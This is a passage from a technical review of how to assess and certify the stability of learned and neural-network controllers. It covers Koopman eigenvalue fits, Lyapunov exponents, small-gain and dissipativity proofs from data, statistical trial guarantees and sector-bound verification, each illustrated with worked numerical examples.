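The Acrobot result is hard to reconcile with those for CartPole and LunarLander. A smaller eigenvalue means that disturbances die away faster, which is the usual definition of greater stability, and Redman interprets the same change this way on the other two tasks. A good swing may leave a quickly fading pattern in the data, but that explanation depends on knowing the task, because the eigenvalues alone could not distinguish a swing from a soft landing.

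A more basic problem is that the fitted eigenvalue changed during training while the physics of the task did not. In standard CartPole, a slight lean of an uncontrolled pole grows by about 8% per step, so the plant has an eigenvalue of about 1.08 near the upright position, whichever agent controls it. A fit that fully separated the plant from the agent would give this value at every checkpoint. The fitted eigenvalue must therefore partly reflect which states the agent visited and how its actions depended on them.

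An example from Proctor and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. The plant is x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), and the controller applies u(t) = −x(t), so x halves at every step. Proctor and colleagues fit the model x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) and recover the unstable value a = 1.5, but only because they tell the algorithm that b = 1. If the algorithm has to estimate both numbers, any pair with a − b = 0.5 fits the data perfectly. The standard calculation picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, a = 0.25 and b = −0.25, which makes the unstable plant look very stable and gives the input's effect the wrong sign.

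A and B are easier to separate for Redman's agents, because the agents choose from a short list of actions and may choose partly at random. The randomness helps in the same way as the coin flips in the closed-loop tests described earlier. However, agents usually act less randomly as they learn, so A and B could become harder to separate during training, and this alone could shift the eigenvalue. One could check by replacing a tenth of the actions with random ones at every checkpoint and seeing whether the trend remains.

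The rank depends on the threshold below which the software treats a number as zero. It may also include a direction that the agent cannot influence, because Redman gives each action a separate input and exactly one of these inputs is on at any time, so their sum never changes.

Redman accepted a model only if its mean squared reconstruction error was below 0.01. In CartPole, meeting this threshold is weak evidence that a model predicts the pole's angle well, because a trial ends when the pole leans by more than 0.21 radians (12 degrees). A model that always predicted an upright pole would have a mean squared angle error below 0.01 as long as the typical lean was under 0.1 radians. The other state variables may vary more, so the threshold could be a stricter test for them. Meeting it is no evidence that the model is accurate in states the agent never visited, such as a pole leaning at 30 degrees.

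The measures could still serve as warning signs, since a number can be useful for forecasting even if its physical meaning is unclear. Redman made a prediction before the extra training, which counts in its favour. But the prediction concerned one algorithm on one easy task, where more training would probably have raised the reward anyway. It would be more convincing if, among the 25 runs, those whose eigenvalues fell first were also the first to improve. The measures should also forecast better than simpler ones, such as the pole's average lean.

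### How fast small differences grow

Lyapunov exponents measure stability without a fitted model. Run the same agent twice from almost identical states, and let d(t) be the distance between the two runs after t steps. The largest exponent is

λ = (1/t) ln(d(t)/d(0)),

in the limit of a tiny initial distance and a long run. For a linear loop with a single pole, λ is the logarithm of the pole's size. The cruise-control loop has λ = ln 0.4 = −0.92 with k = 1 and λ = ln 1.1 = 0.10 with k = 4.

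A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as state variables, one for each independent direction of disturbance. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum of them all is negative, the system is usually chaotic, meaning nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a limited region.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which agents control simulated bodies. They trained three agents on each task with each of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3). They displaced each of 20 starting states by 10⁻⁴ and followed the effect for 1,000 steps, rescaling the displacement every ten steps to keep it small.

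When no actions were applied, the largest Lyapunov exponent was about zero on every task. The SAC and TD3 agents made it negative on the three simplest tasks, while Dreamer V3 made it slightly positive. On the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah", all three algorithms produced chaos. For one SAC agent, tilting the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start made the rewards diverge after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably.

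Young and Pugeault then tried to remove the chaos through training. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate what will happen next. They had it simulate three futures from each state and penalised the policy when these differed.

| Task | Largest exponent | Largest exponent with penalty | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | +1.3% |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | −0.8% |
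| Cart-pole, swing up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | +10.9% |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | −1.2% |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | +0.2% |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | +8.1% |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | −8.5% |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative on only one. When Young and Pugeault added noise to the observations, the penalised agents did better than the ordinary ones on four of six tasks and about equally well on the other two.

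These exponents limit how far ahead any fitted model can predict. With an exponent λ of 0.1614, an error grows by 17.5% per step, so an error of 10⁻⁴ reaches 1 after about 57 steps. Knowing the starting state a hundred times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 29 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, as a rough horizon for prediction. Here it is about six steps, the time in which an error grows by a factor of 2.7.

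A chaotic walker can still walk well. The unpenalised agent earned 948.6 out of 1,000 on the walking task, so its trajectories presumably separated into different but equally good ways of walking. It may also be possible to predict averages without predicting every detail. The linear models of Cassie, for instance, predicted its speed rather than the angle of every joint.

Young and Pugeault's results undermine Redman's assumption that successful agents shouldn't be chaotic. Because of this assumption, Redman leaves out the continuous range of eigenvalues, which a Koopman model of a chaotic system needs in addition to separate ones. The assumption may be reasonable for CartPole, but it was false for every algorithm that Young and Pugeault tested on walking.

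Recent work on agents with memory found stable dynamics rather than chaos. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that solved the same maze or video-game level repeatedly, keeping their memory from one attempt to the next. After a few attempts, the agent's internal activity settled into a loop and returned to it after a disturbance. Lyapunov exponents measured over 1,000 steps were mostly negative for trained networks, meaning that nearby states converged, and positive for untrained ones.

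The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Each new attempt returned the agent to the same starting position, which erased any physical divergence. A maze agent also has only four moves, so a tiny change in its memory usually doesn't change its next move, whereas a walker's motor commands vary continuously. Li and colleagues point out that resets alone don't guarantee a stable loop and warn that agents on continuing tasks may settle at fixed points or behave chaotically.

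Researchers have also used instability as a training goal. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026), agents learn to seek out unstable configurations of simulated pendulums and a swinging gibbon. Without added friction in the joints, the agents took a shortcut by spinning the free joints faster and faster, which suggests that a stability measure can be useful for diagnosis but still fail as a reward.

### Comparing agents with one another

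Two agents can earn the same reward in different ways, and fitted models can be used to measure how much they differ. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that compares the internal dynamics of two networks. It fits a linear model to each network's internal activity, then rotates one model to match the other as closely as possible. The rotation is necessary because the two networks may carry the same quantity in different neurons. The method ignores inputs, so two identical networks can look different if they receive different signals.

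Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, include the inputs by fitting both A and B. The distance between two agents is then the smallest value, over all rotations C, of

‖CB₁ − B₂‖² + ‖CA₁B₁ − A₂B₂‖² + ‖CA₁²B₁ − A₂²B₂‖² + …

Each term compares the effects of a brief input after a given number of steps, so two agents are close if their internal activity responds to inputs in the same way over time.

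The ordinary fitting method works badly when some of the internal activity is hidden, because an input can reach the recorded neurons later through unrecorded ones. Huang and colleagues use a variant that infers the hidden activity from past data. They tested both methods on artificial systems with 20 internal quantities, only two of them visible. The variant scored 0.94 for grouping systems by internal dynamics, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary method, and 0.83 for grouping them by response to inputs, compared with 0.19. A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separated.

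Huang and colleagues then trained 15 simulated flies to find the source of an odour in turbulent wind. The five best succeeded in 20–65% of attempts, and the five worst never succeeded. The best agents responded to inputs in similar ways, while the worst differed from one another and from the best. The two groups' internal dynamics did not differ significantly.

In *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, Mai and Clarke (2026) looked for the same pattern in 100 agents that controlled simulated bodies. Each agent passed its observations through a randomly generated recurrent network, and training changed only the policy that read the network's activity. Rewards varied widely, from 221 to 3,010 on a hopping task. Eight standard statistics of the networks' wiring didn't predict these differences in reward. But on a swimming task, the ten best agents had similar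 dynamics, while the dynamics of the ten worst varied.

Mai and Clarke conclude that the task forces successful agents to converge on the same dynamics. This is doubtful because training never changed the recurrent networks in their experiment. The task may instead have favoured networks that were already alike, or the successful agents may have swum in similar ways, which gave their networks similar inputs and made the fitted models look similar. Each network also had only one training run, so luck in training may account for some of the differences in reward.

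The variant that infers hidden activity also failed on these networks, producing distances above a million, so Mai and Clarke returned to the ordinary method. This is a bad sign for using the variant on larger agents, and none of the agents in these comparisons is close to the size of a vision-language-action policy.

Similar behaviour could also explain part of the result for the simulated flies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of state and input can be impossible to separate when the input depends linearly on the state, and an agent's movements always partly determine what it senses next. A researcher could reduce this problem by feeding every agent the same recorded observations, with some random variation added, and refitting the models. If the successful agents' models were still similar, the similarity would be in the networks and not just in what the agents had experienced.

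## When does a fitted model give a guarantee?

A fitted model describes one system, but many systems could usually have produced the same data. A guarantee has to hold for all of them, because nobody can tell which one did. Data alone never rule out enough of them, so every guarantee also needs assumptions.

We assume that the cruise-control car obeys x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), where the disturbance w never exceeds 0.1 metres per second in size. In the first of the four rows of measurements, a pedal position of 2 takes the speed from 0 to 1.1, so 2b must lie between 1.0 and 1.2. With similar limits from the other rows, the possible values of (a, b) form a small triangle, with a between 0.882 and 0.909 and b between 0.500 and 0.509. The least-squares estimates, a = 0.899 and b = 0.490, lie just outside this triangle because they imply a disturbance of 0.12 in the first second.

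Now let the controller have k = 3.5, and vary the assumed limit on w.

| Assumed limit on w | Cars that fit the four rows | Pole of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | None | |
| 0.1 | a from 0.882 to 0.909, b from 0.500 to 0.509 | −0.89 to −0.84 |
| 0.2 | a from 0.789 to 1.000, b from 0.450 to 0.559 | −1.06 to −0.58 |

A limit of 0.1 certifies the loop because every possible car is stable. With a limit of 0.2, some possible cars are unstable, so the certificate is lost, even though the car that produced the data was stable. The recording rules out a limit of 0.09, but choosing between 0.1 and 0.2 requires knowledge of wind and roads.

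### Data can refute a model but not prove it

A model with a stated error bound describes a set of systems. Suppose a model predicts an output of 2 for a constant input of 1, and allows an error of 0.2 per unit of input plus 0.1 of measurement noise. A reading of 2.5 refutes the model, because it differs from the prediction by 0.5 and the two allowances total only 0.3. A reading of 2.25 doesn't refute it, but the next experiment still might.

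*Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) gives a general test of whether a model, with stated bounds on its error and on the noise, is consistent with a recording. The test finds the smallest noise and model error that would together reproduce the recording exactly. If these exceed the bounds, the engineer should discard the model. Smith and Doyle call the word "validation" misleading, because experiments can only invalidate a model.

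The test also doesn't show what caused a mismatch. In the example, the gap of 0.5 could be all noise, all model error or a mixture. Doubling the input would help tell them apart, since model error would roughly double and noise would not. Noise added to a measurement cannot make a linear loop unstable but model error can, so an engineer who blames every mismatch on noise may miss the risk of instability.

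The method's assumptions concern the model and not the physical system, so engineers can apply it to a robot whose behaviour they don't understand. They can also run it continuously to monitor the robot. If the model error needed to explain the data grows slowly, a part may be wearing out, while a sudden jump suggests a failure. However, the 1992 version assumes signals of limited energy and frequency-domain measurements, which Smith and Doyle consider very restrictive for designing experiments.

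### The small-gain theorem

An engineer who has an error bound can use the small-gain theorem to prove stability. The size of a signal is defined here as the square root of the sum of its squared values, and the gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size. This definition works for both linear and nonlinear systems, according to lecture notes from Lund University.

Treat the real system as the fitted model plus an error, and divide the loop into two blocks. One block is the error, with input v and output e. The other is everything else in the loop. If the error has a gain of at most 0.2 and everything else has a gain of 3, then

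|e| ≤ 0.2|v| and |v| ≤ 3|e| + |r|,

where the bars denote size and r is the effect of commands and disturbances from outside. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives |v| ≤ 0.6|v| + |r|, so |v| ≤ 2.5|r|. A limited disturbance can cause only a limited response.

In general, the loop is stable if each block is stable on its own and the product of their gains is less than one. If the true error has a gain of 0.35, the product is 1.05, and the argument no longer gives a bound on v.

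Losing the certificate doesn't necessarily make the loop unstable. Let the car have a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 exactly, and let the network's output be −3.467x plus an error e. Then

x(t+1) = −0.8335x(t) + 0.5e(t),

and the gain from e to x is 0.5/(1 − 0.8335), or about 3. If the network reacts more strongly than the model by 0.35x, it acts like a controller with k = 3.817. This is just above 3.8, where the loop becomes unstable. If it reacts more weakly by 0.35x, k is 3.117 and the loop is stable.

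The theorem treats these two cases alike because it uses only the size of the error. For the gentler controller with k = 1, the gain from e to x is 0.83, so the theorem allows errors of up to 1.2|x|. An error of +1.2x would bring the car to the edge of instability, but an error of −2.7x would be harmless. For dynamic systems, the theorem also leaves out the error's timing, or phase. A chapter on model uncertainty from MIT OpenCourseWare warns that results may be conservative for this reason.

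For linear systems, the condition is also necessary. If the product can reach one, some error within the bound will make the loop unstable. NASA's workshop lecture *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) proves this by constructing such an error, which engineers can try in a nonlinear simulation. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* extends the result to nonlinear errors, using a modified definition of gain.

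The theorem is useful for neural networks because the error need not be linear. Zames (1966) derived conditions of this kind in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, without assuming at the start that the system was linear or time-invariant. An engineer can fit a linear model to a network and put everything the model misses into the error block.

The bound is hard to obtain because tests give only a lower limit on the error's gain. Ljung (2001), in *Estimating Linear Time-Invariant Models of Nonlinear Time-Varying Systems*, notes that standard identification methods give an uncertainty region along with the model. But that region can be too small when the system is nonlinear, as it was for the circuit with the stiffening spring.

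The bound also usually varies with frequency. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that models tend to be accurate for slow signals and less accurate for fast ones. If the blocks are linear, an engineer can use this by requiring the product of the gains to stay below one at each frequency. A model can then be quite wrong about fast signals if the rest of the loop barely responds to them.

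Glad, Helmersson and colleagues (2005), in *Controllers for Amplitude Limited Model Error Models*, also point out that an error bound typically holds only for inputs of limited amplitude, so the controller should respect the same limit. Suppose the bound of 0.2 holds only while v stays below 1. Since |v| ≤ 2.5|r|, the certificate covers only outside signals with a total size below 0.4. A harder push could take the robot to a region where the error is larger and the certificate does not apply.

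### Reading a gain directly from a recording

For linear systems, an engineer can calculate a gain directly from a recording, without fitting a model. The method uses the fundamental lemma, which Jan Willems and colleagues proved in 2005 and Sivaranjani and colleagues review. The lemma applies to a linear, time-invariant system with n states that is controllable, meaning that its inputs can bring it to any state. The input used to make the recording must be persistently exciting of order n + L. The possible L-step recordings of the system are then exactly the weighted sums of the overlapping L-step windows of the original recording.

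The cruise-control car has one state and one input, so two-step windows require an input that is persistently exciting of order 3, and therefore a recording of at least five steps. Here is a recording without noise.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Suppose we want to predict the next speed when the speed is 2 and the pedal is at 1. The window starting at second 2 has a pedal of 2, a speed of 0 and a next speed of 1. The window starting at second 3 has a pedal of 0, a speed of 1 and a next speed of 0.9. Adding half of the earlier window to twice the later one gives a pedal of 1, a speed of 2 and a next speed of 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3. The car's equation gives the same answer, but we didn't need to calculate a or b.

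The same idea can establish dissipativity, which is a limit on the energy a system can supply. Imagine that the system holds a store of energy V(x), which is never negative. At each step the store can rise by no more than a supply s(u, y) that depends on the input and output. If s = γ²u² − y², adding up all the steps gives

Σy² ≤ γ²Σu² + V(x(0)),

so a system that starts with an empty store has a gain of at most γ. The choice s = uy gives a different property, passivity, which means that the system never returns more energy than it has received or stored.

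For the car, with y = x, the store V = 10x² proves that the gain is at most 5. The rise in the store minus the supply is

10(0.9x + 0.5u)² − 10x² − (25u² − x²) = −0.9(x − 5u)²,

which is never positive. This agrees with the amplification of 5 that we found for very slow pedal movements.

Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Verifying dissipativity properties from noise-corrupted input-state data*, show how to find the smallest γ from data alone. Put the recorded states in a matrix X, with one column per step, the states one step later in X₊, the inputs in U and the outputs in Y. Then choose a matrix P to

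minimise γ² subject to P ⪰ 0 and X₊ᵀPX₊ − XᵀPX − γ²UᵀU + YᵀY ⪯ 0.

Here V(x) = xᵀPx, and M ⪯ 0 means that vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every vector v. The entries of v act as weights on the recorded steps, as in the fundamental lemma. The constraint therefore requires the energy inequality to hold for every weighted combination of recorded steps. If the recording is rich enough, these combinations include every step the system could take. Standard software can solve the problem, and the resulting limit holds for all future time, not only for the length of the recording.

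Checking dissipativity directly from data, without first fitting a model, still requires informative data. Van Waarde, Camlibel and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven dissipativity analysis*, prove that noise-free data can verify dissipativity only if they also identify the system uniquely. They point out that the direct method is then conceptually equivalent to fitting a model and checking it.

### What noise does to the bound

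When the recording is noisy, many pairs of matrices A and B could have produced it, and the energy inequality has to hold for all of them. They can't be checked one at a time, so Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data*, describe the whole set with one quadratic inequality, based on an assumed limit on the noise. They then look for a store of energy and a positive number τ such that the energy inequality, adjusted by τ times the quadratic expression describing the set, always holds. If both exist, every system in the set satisfies the gain limit.

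In a simulated test, the true gain was 11.44. The calculated limits were always above it, and longer recordings generally brought them closer.

A more revealing test used two real water tanks, with a pump feeding the first and the first draining into the second. Koch and colleagues varied the pump's voltage around a steady state for 18 seconds and measured both water levels every 0.4 seconds. An ordinary fit using the physics of the tanks gave a gain of 6.85, and one using plain least squares gave 5.20, both without a guarantee.

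| Assumed noise limit | Result of the direct method |
|---|---|
| 0.0077 or less | No gain found, because the data contradict the assumption |
| 0.008 | Gain of at most 7.92 |
| 0.0115 or more | No gain found, because too many systems fit |

The data seem to support only the lower end of an interval for the noise limit, although Koch and colleagues remark that they implicitly reveal a reasonable interval. The noise must sometimes have exceeded 0.0077, but the method's failure at 0.0115 doesn't show that the noise was smaller than that. If the noise could reach 0.012, the figure of 7.92 is not guaranteed.

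If the assumption is right, however, an engineer could connect any stable controller with a gain below 1/7.92, or about 0.126, even a neural network that nobody can interpret. The small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop would be stable.

The tank experiment measured every state. With only inputs and outputs, the engineer has to reconstruct the state from the last few steps, and the number of steps needed matters. Koch and colleagues found that their method worked well in numerical examples when they knew this number, but gave no reasonable limits when they overestimated it. An outsider testing a learned controller will rarely know the number.

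Linearity is an even stronger assumption. The method assumes that mixtures of recorded steps are also possible steps, which is false for a nonlinear system. Suppose a network returns −x while x is between −1 and 1, and −4x outside that range. If x stays between −1 and 1 throughout the recording, the calculation would give a gain of 1, although the true gain is 4. The water tanks are nonlinear too, so the limit of 7.92 applies only near the steady state. Koch and colleagues note that methods for general nonlinear systems exist but need large or even huge numbers of recordings.

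### Limiting what happens between samples

If a controller is nonlinear but has no memory, a known Lipschitz constant can replace the assumption of linearity. If f has Lipschitz constant K, its output can't change by more than K times the distance between two inputs. A single query at xᵢ therefore limits the output everywhere else:

f(xᵢ) − K|x − xᵢ| ≤ f(x) ≤ f(xᵢ) + K|x − xᵢ|.

With many queries, the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits form a band that must contain the function.

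To predict the output to within 0.1 when K = 10, we need every point to be within 0.01 of a query. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and we measure distance by the largest change in any one input, each query covers a cube with sides of 0.02, so the grid needs 50 points per axis.

| Number of inputs | Queries for K = 10 | Queries for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 125 |
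| 48 | 3.6 × 10⁸¹ | 3.6 × 10³³ |

For the walking controller with 48 measurements, the method is impractical even if the function is ten times smoother. It may still be practical if the engineer can show that the measurements vary in only a few independent ways during normal use, but the guarantee then covers only the measurements that occur in normal use.

For the cruise control, which reads a single number, 50 queries would be enough. Suppose they show that the network stays within 0.1 of u = −x for speeds within half a metre per second of the cruising speed. Then x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + 0.5e(t), where the deviation e is no larger than 0.1 in size. The speed error eventually stays near or below 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083 metres per second. This conclusion is weaker than the small-gain theorem's, because the allowed deviation doesn't shrink as the speed approaches its target, but it is probably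 good enough for a car.

Testing can't establish the constant K, because the controller's response could be steeper between the tested inputs than any slope the tests measured. K has to come from the network's weights or from how it was trained.

The band is also useful for refuting a model. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) describes a method that builds such bands from earlier samples of an unknown system, then checks whether a new recording could have come from it. A recording that leaves the band must come from a different system, but one that stays inside could also come from a different system that fits the band. An engineer could use this method to detect that a software update had changed a controller.

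### Guarantees from repeated trials

Statistical guarantees need no model and no limit on the network, which makes them attractive for large policies. If a robot fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 3,000 gives p ≈ 0.001. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With one failure in 3,000, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

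The result covers only the conditions from which the engineer drew the trials. If every trial was on a dry floor, but 2% of real floors are wet and the robot always falls on them, the true failure rate is at least 2%. The failure rate is also per trial, so the risk is higher over longer use. If each trial lasted one minute, a failure rate of 0.1% means a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 minutes of use.

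The trials also have to be new. An engineer who adjusts a controller until it passes 3,000 tests can't use those tests as independent evidence, since the controller may suit them unusually well. The scenario approach corrects for this. The engineer draws random situations, chooses the best design that works in all of them, and then uses a formula to calculate an upper limit on how often that design will fail in a new situation. For a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, about 3,000 situations are again enough if the design has one adjustable number, but about 15,700 are needed if it has ten. The standard formula requires a convex problem, which roughly means one without separate local optima. It can apply to choosing the gains of a simple safety filter, but not to training a neural network.

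Conformal prediction puts a limit on a model's errors instead of on failures. An engineer can run the robot 99 times, record the model's largest error in each run, and sort these errors. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the 95th smallest of the original errors. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will give a limit too large to be useful.

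The Cassie planner, for example, needed a buffer around obstacles but had no measured basis for its width, which this method could provide. However, the 95% is an average, so the limit might hold in 99% of runs on flat floors and only 60% on slopes. A wider buffer also changes the robot's route, so the next run no longer comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. The engineer would have to fix the buffer's width and then collect new runs with it.

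### A stability theorem for finite data

Counting failures gives no information about what happens after a trial ends. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to prove from finitely many recordings that a loop will probably be stable forever. They call a loop stable if the average squared distance from the target tends to zero.

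The theorem uses a Lyapunov function V, which resembles the store of energy above. Let c be the squared distance from the target, capped at a maximum value C. V must lie between α₁c and α₂c for some positive constants α₁ and α₂. The engineer records M runs of T steps and calculates the average, over all the steps, of

V(next state) − V(current state) + α₃c(current state).

The theorem has two conditions on the data. The average must be −ε or lower, for some positive ε, and the runs must be long enough:

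T ≥ ((α₂ + α₃)C/ε)^(1/(1 − ρ)).

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the robot settles into its long-run behaviour. Han and colleagues assume that this long-run behaviour exists and is unique, that the starting states cover a region around the target, and that ρ is known. Under these assumptions, the stated probability of stability rises towards one as the engineer collects more and longer runs.

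No data can satisfy both conditions. V starts at no more than α₂C and can't fall below zero, so its average fall per step over T steps is at most α₂C/T. An average fall of ε is therefore possible only if T is at most α₂C/ε. But the other condition requires T to be at least (α₂ + α₃)C/ε, which is larger.

The paper's CartPole test illustrates the conflict. It used ε = 0.0001, α₃ = 0.005 and C = 1,000, and the form of V makes α₂ at least 0.01. With α₂ = 0.01, T would have to be both at most 100,000 and more than 150,000. The test runs had 250 steps.

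The training method may still be useful. In simulation, the resulting controller steadied the cart and pole from several starting positions, while a standard algorithm, REINFORCE, left the cart off target and the pole oscillating. But these are only a few runs, and the theorem as published doesn't extend the result beyond them. Counting how often new runs end near the target would support a more modest claim without these difficulties.

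### Stability margins in flight control

Aircraft engineers have long accepted two margins as a simpler kind of evidence. One is the phase margin already described for pilots. The other is the gain margin, the factor by which the amplification around a loop could rise before the loop became unstable. A common requirement for military aircraft is a gain margin of 6 decibels, or a factor of two, and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The pilot with a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds would narrowly fail both, with a gain margin of 1.96 and a phase margin of 44 degrees.

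Engineers can measure stability margins on the real aircraft by adding a test signal and recording the frequency response. This requires no access to the controller's internals, which makes it especially useful for learned controllers. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-free reinforcement learning is more sensitive than expected to small effects missing from its state, such as the electrical delay in a motor. Controllers had to give up a good deal of performance to stay stable. A margin test could reveal this sensitivity before the robot is run with a slower motor.

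Each margin, however, applies only when one thing changes, so engineers also plot the frequency response around the loop as a curve in the complex plane. The loop is about to become unstable when the curve reaches −1, where a signal returns at full strength and reinforces itself. As LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* explains, a model's error bound puts a circle around each point of the curve, and the real loop may be unstable if any circle includes −1.

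For the pilot in the example, the closest approach to −1 is 0.44. This is closer than the gain margin alone suggests, because a change in gain alone would have to close a gap of 0.49. Raising the gain by 64% and adding 15 degrees of lag would together make the loop oscillate, although it could easily tolerate either change alone.

Loops with many motors have a similar problem, because small changes in several motors at once may destabilise the system when a large change in one does not. Measuring one loop at a time on a robot with 12 motors would miss these combinations. Safonov and Athans (1979) developed theory for systems with several loops in *A Multiloop Generalization of the Circle Criterion for Stability Margin Analysis*. Lehtomaki (1981) generalised the distance to −1 to linear systems with several inputs and outputs.

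Even for a single loop, a stability margin describes only small movements around one operating point. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and the controller is u = −0.7x. The gain could triple or fall by two-thirds, and the loop would remain stable near zero. But these margins don't account for limits on the motor. If the motor can only supply u between −1 and 1, then from x = 5.1 even the strongest correction, u = −1, gives 1.2 × 5.1 − 1 = 5.12, and the state drifts away faster and faster.

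A controller that keeps learning can also use up its own margin, as the cruise control would if its gain kept rising. The history in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is a practical concern. From 2006 to 2008, NASA flew a modified F-15B fighter with a neural network that adapted during flight. The network improved pitch control in tests that simulated structural damage. In tests with control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations.

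Changes to the network's inputs and learning rules later improved the results. But Emami and colleagues list unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the programme's lessons. NASA made thorough validation and verification a main aim of its next project. Emami and colleagues also warn that fast learning can create high gains, which push actuators to their limits and excite motions the model leaves out. For a learning controller, engineers would need to limit how far the gains can move and check the margins over that whole range.

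The table compares the evidence that each method needs with what it can establish.

| Route | Main assumptions | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gain theorem | A sound limit on the model's error at the amplitudes that occur | Enough to fit a model, plus outside knowledge for the error limit | Stability for every system within the limit |
| Gain from a recording | Linear, time-invariant system and a known limit on noise | One sufficiently varied recording, such as 18 seconds for the tanks | A limit on gain or energy for every system that fits |
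| Lipschitz bound | A known constant and no memory | 50 queries per axis for K = 10 and an error of 0.1 | A limit on the output throughout the tested region |
| Independent trials | Trials drawn from the conditions of use | 3,000 without a failure | A failure rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Scenario approach | The same, plus a convex design problem | About 15,700 situations for ten adjustable numbers | The same limit for the chosen design |
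| Conformal prediction | New runs that resemble the recorded ones | At least 19 runs for a 95% limit | A limit on the model's error that holds in 95% of runs on average |
| Gain and phase margins | Nearly linear behaviour and a fixed controller | A frequency response at each operating point | The change in gain or lag that the loop can tolerate there |

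## What does access to the network's weights add?

An engineer who has the network's weights can calculate a Lipschitz constant for it, which tests can't establish. The weights can also be used to prove sharper results about the closed loop, and these proofs don't require knowing what any neuron represents.

### A loop that fails outside the tested range

Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), whose errors grow by 20% per step without control. The controller is about the smallest possible network, a single neuron with u = −tanh(x). The function tanh is nearly equal to its input close to zero and levels off at 1 or −1 for large inputs. The closed loop is

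x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − tanh(x(t)).

If the test signals keep x within 0.1 of zero, tanh(x) differs from x by less than half a percent, and the fit gives x(t+1) = 0.2x(t). This model is stable for every starting value. It predicts that a disturbance of 4 will shrink below 0.1 in three steps, but in the real loop this takes ten steps. A disturbance of 5.1 grows to 5.25 after five steps in the real loop and keeps growing.

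The network's formula shows where the boundary lies. Let δ = tanh(x)/x, so that x(t+1) = (1.2 − δ)x(t). The state shrinks when δ is between 0.2 and 2.2. Near zero, δ is about 1, and it falls steadily as x grows, reaching 0.2 just below x = 5. The loop therefore converges from every smaller starting value and diverges from every larger one.

### Replacing each neuron with an inequality

Nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of neurons, so engineers replace each neuron with an inequality that its input and output must satisfy. While x is between −3.99 and 3.99, tanh(x)/x stays between 0.25 and 1. This is a sector bound, since the graph lies in the wedge between two straight lines. With w = tanh(x), it becomes a quadratic constraint:

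(w − 0.25x)(x − w) ≥ 0.

To prove convergence, we multiply the constraint by a well-chosen positive number, here 1.92, and add it to the change in x² over one step:

(1.2x − w)² − x² + 1.92(w − 0.25x)(x − w) = −0.04x² − 0.92w².

The right side is negative unless x is zero. The term we added is never negative, so x² must fall at every step. A lower slope closer to 0.2, with a multiplier near 2.5, extends the proof almost to the true boundary.

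For a whole network, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a region of states and calculate the range of each neuron's input there.
2. Turn each range into a sector bound.
3. Search for a matrix P and one non-negative multiplier per neuron that together prove that V(x) = xᵀPx falls at every step.
4. Find the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ c that fits inside the region. Every state in it converges.

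The third step is to solve a semidefinite program, the same type of problem used earlier to compute a gain from recorded data. Its matrix has a row for each state and each neuron, so the Cassie policy, with 1,024 hidden units, would need more than a thousand rows. The method can also fail to prove that a stable loop is stable, because it lets each neuron take any value in its wedge, including combinations that the network never produces.

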